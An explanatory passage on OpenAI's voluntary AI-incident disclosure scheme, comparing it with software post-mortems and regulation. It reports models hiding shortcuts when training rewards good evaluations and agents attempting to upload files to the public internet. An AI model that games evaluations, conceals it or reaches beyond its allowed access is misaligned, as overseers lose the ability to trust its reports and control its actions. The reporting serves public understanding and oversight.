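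Fried and Sabin write that many security experts have cautioned that basic controls could have prevented many incidents of this kind. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed, blaming both insufficient controls and models that had improved faster than expected. For example, blocking an agent's access to the public internet prevents it from uploading files there, whatever triggered the attempt.

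The scheme resembles the software tradition in its speed. Anthropic published its 2025 post-mortem five days after reporting that it had dealt with all three faults, and its 2026 one three days after the last fix. But customers had noticed those problems and wanted an explanation. Nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed a strange summary in a training run, so the public learns of such cases only if the company looks for them and chooses to publish, and a deadline does not help until it does. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about 11 months before the announcement.

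A model's behavior is also harder to explain than a crash. CrowdStrike could name the field that its code failed to supply, and other programmers could check their own code for the same mistake. Anthropic had to revise its explanation of the security-test incidents within two months. Early reports on a model will often have to separate its recorded actions from explanations that may be guesses.

The Associated Press's *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour* (2026) quotes one such guess from Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, who also runs an AI security company. He found it unsurprising that models hide their shortcuts when training rewards them for a good evaluation. If OpenAI could confirm this explanation, it would be useful to other developers, because they train their models in similar ways.

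Some of the most detailed accounts of software failures came from outsiders with the power to demand evidence. The SEC investigated Knight, and an independent panel reviewed NATS. OpenAI's scheme lets the company decide whether to publish. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that legislators should expand existing laws to cover such incidents at every company. Fortune found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose them. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents to regulators. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German website, but would not say when.
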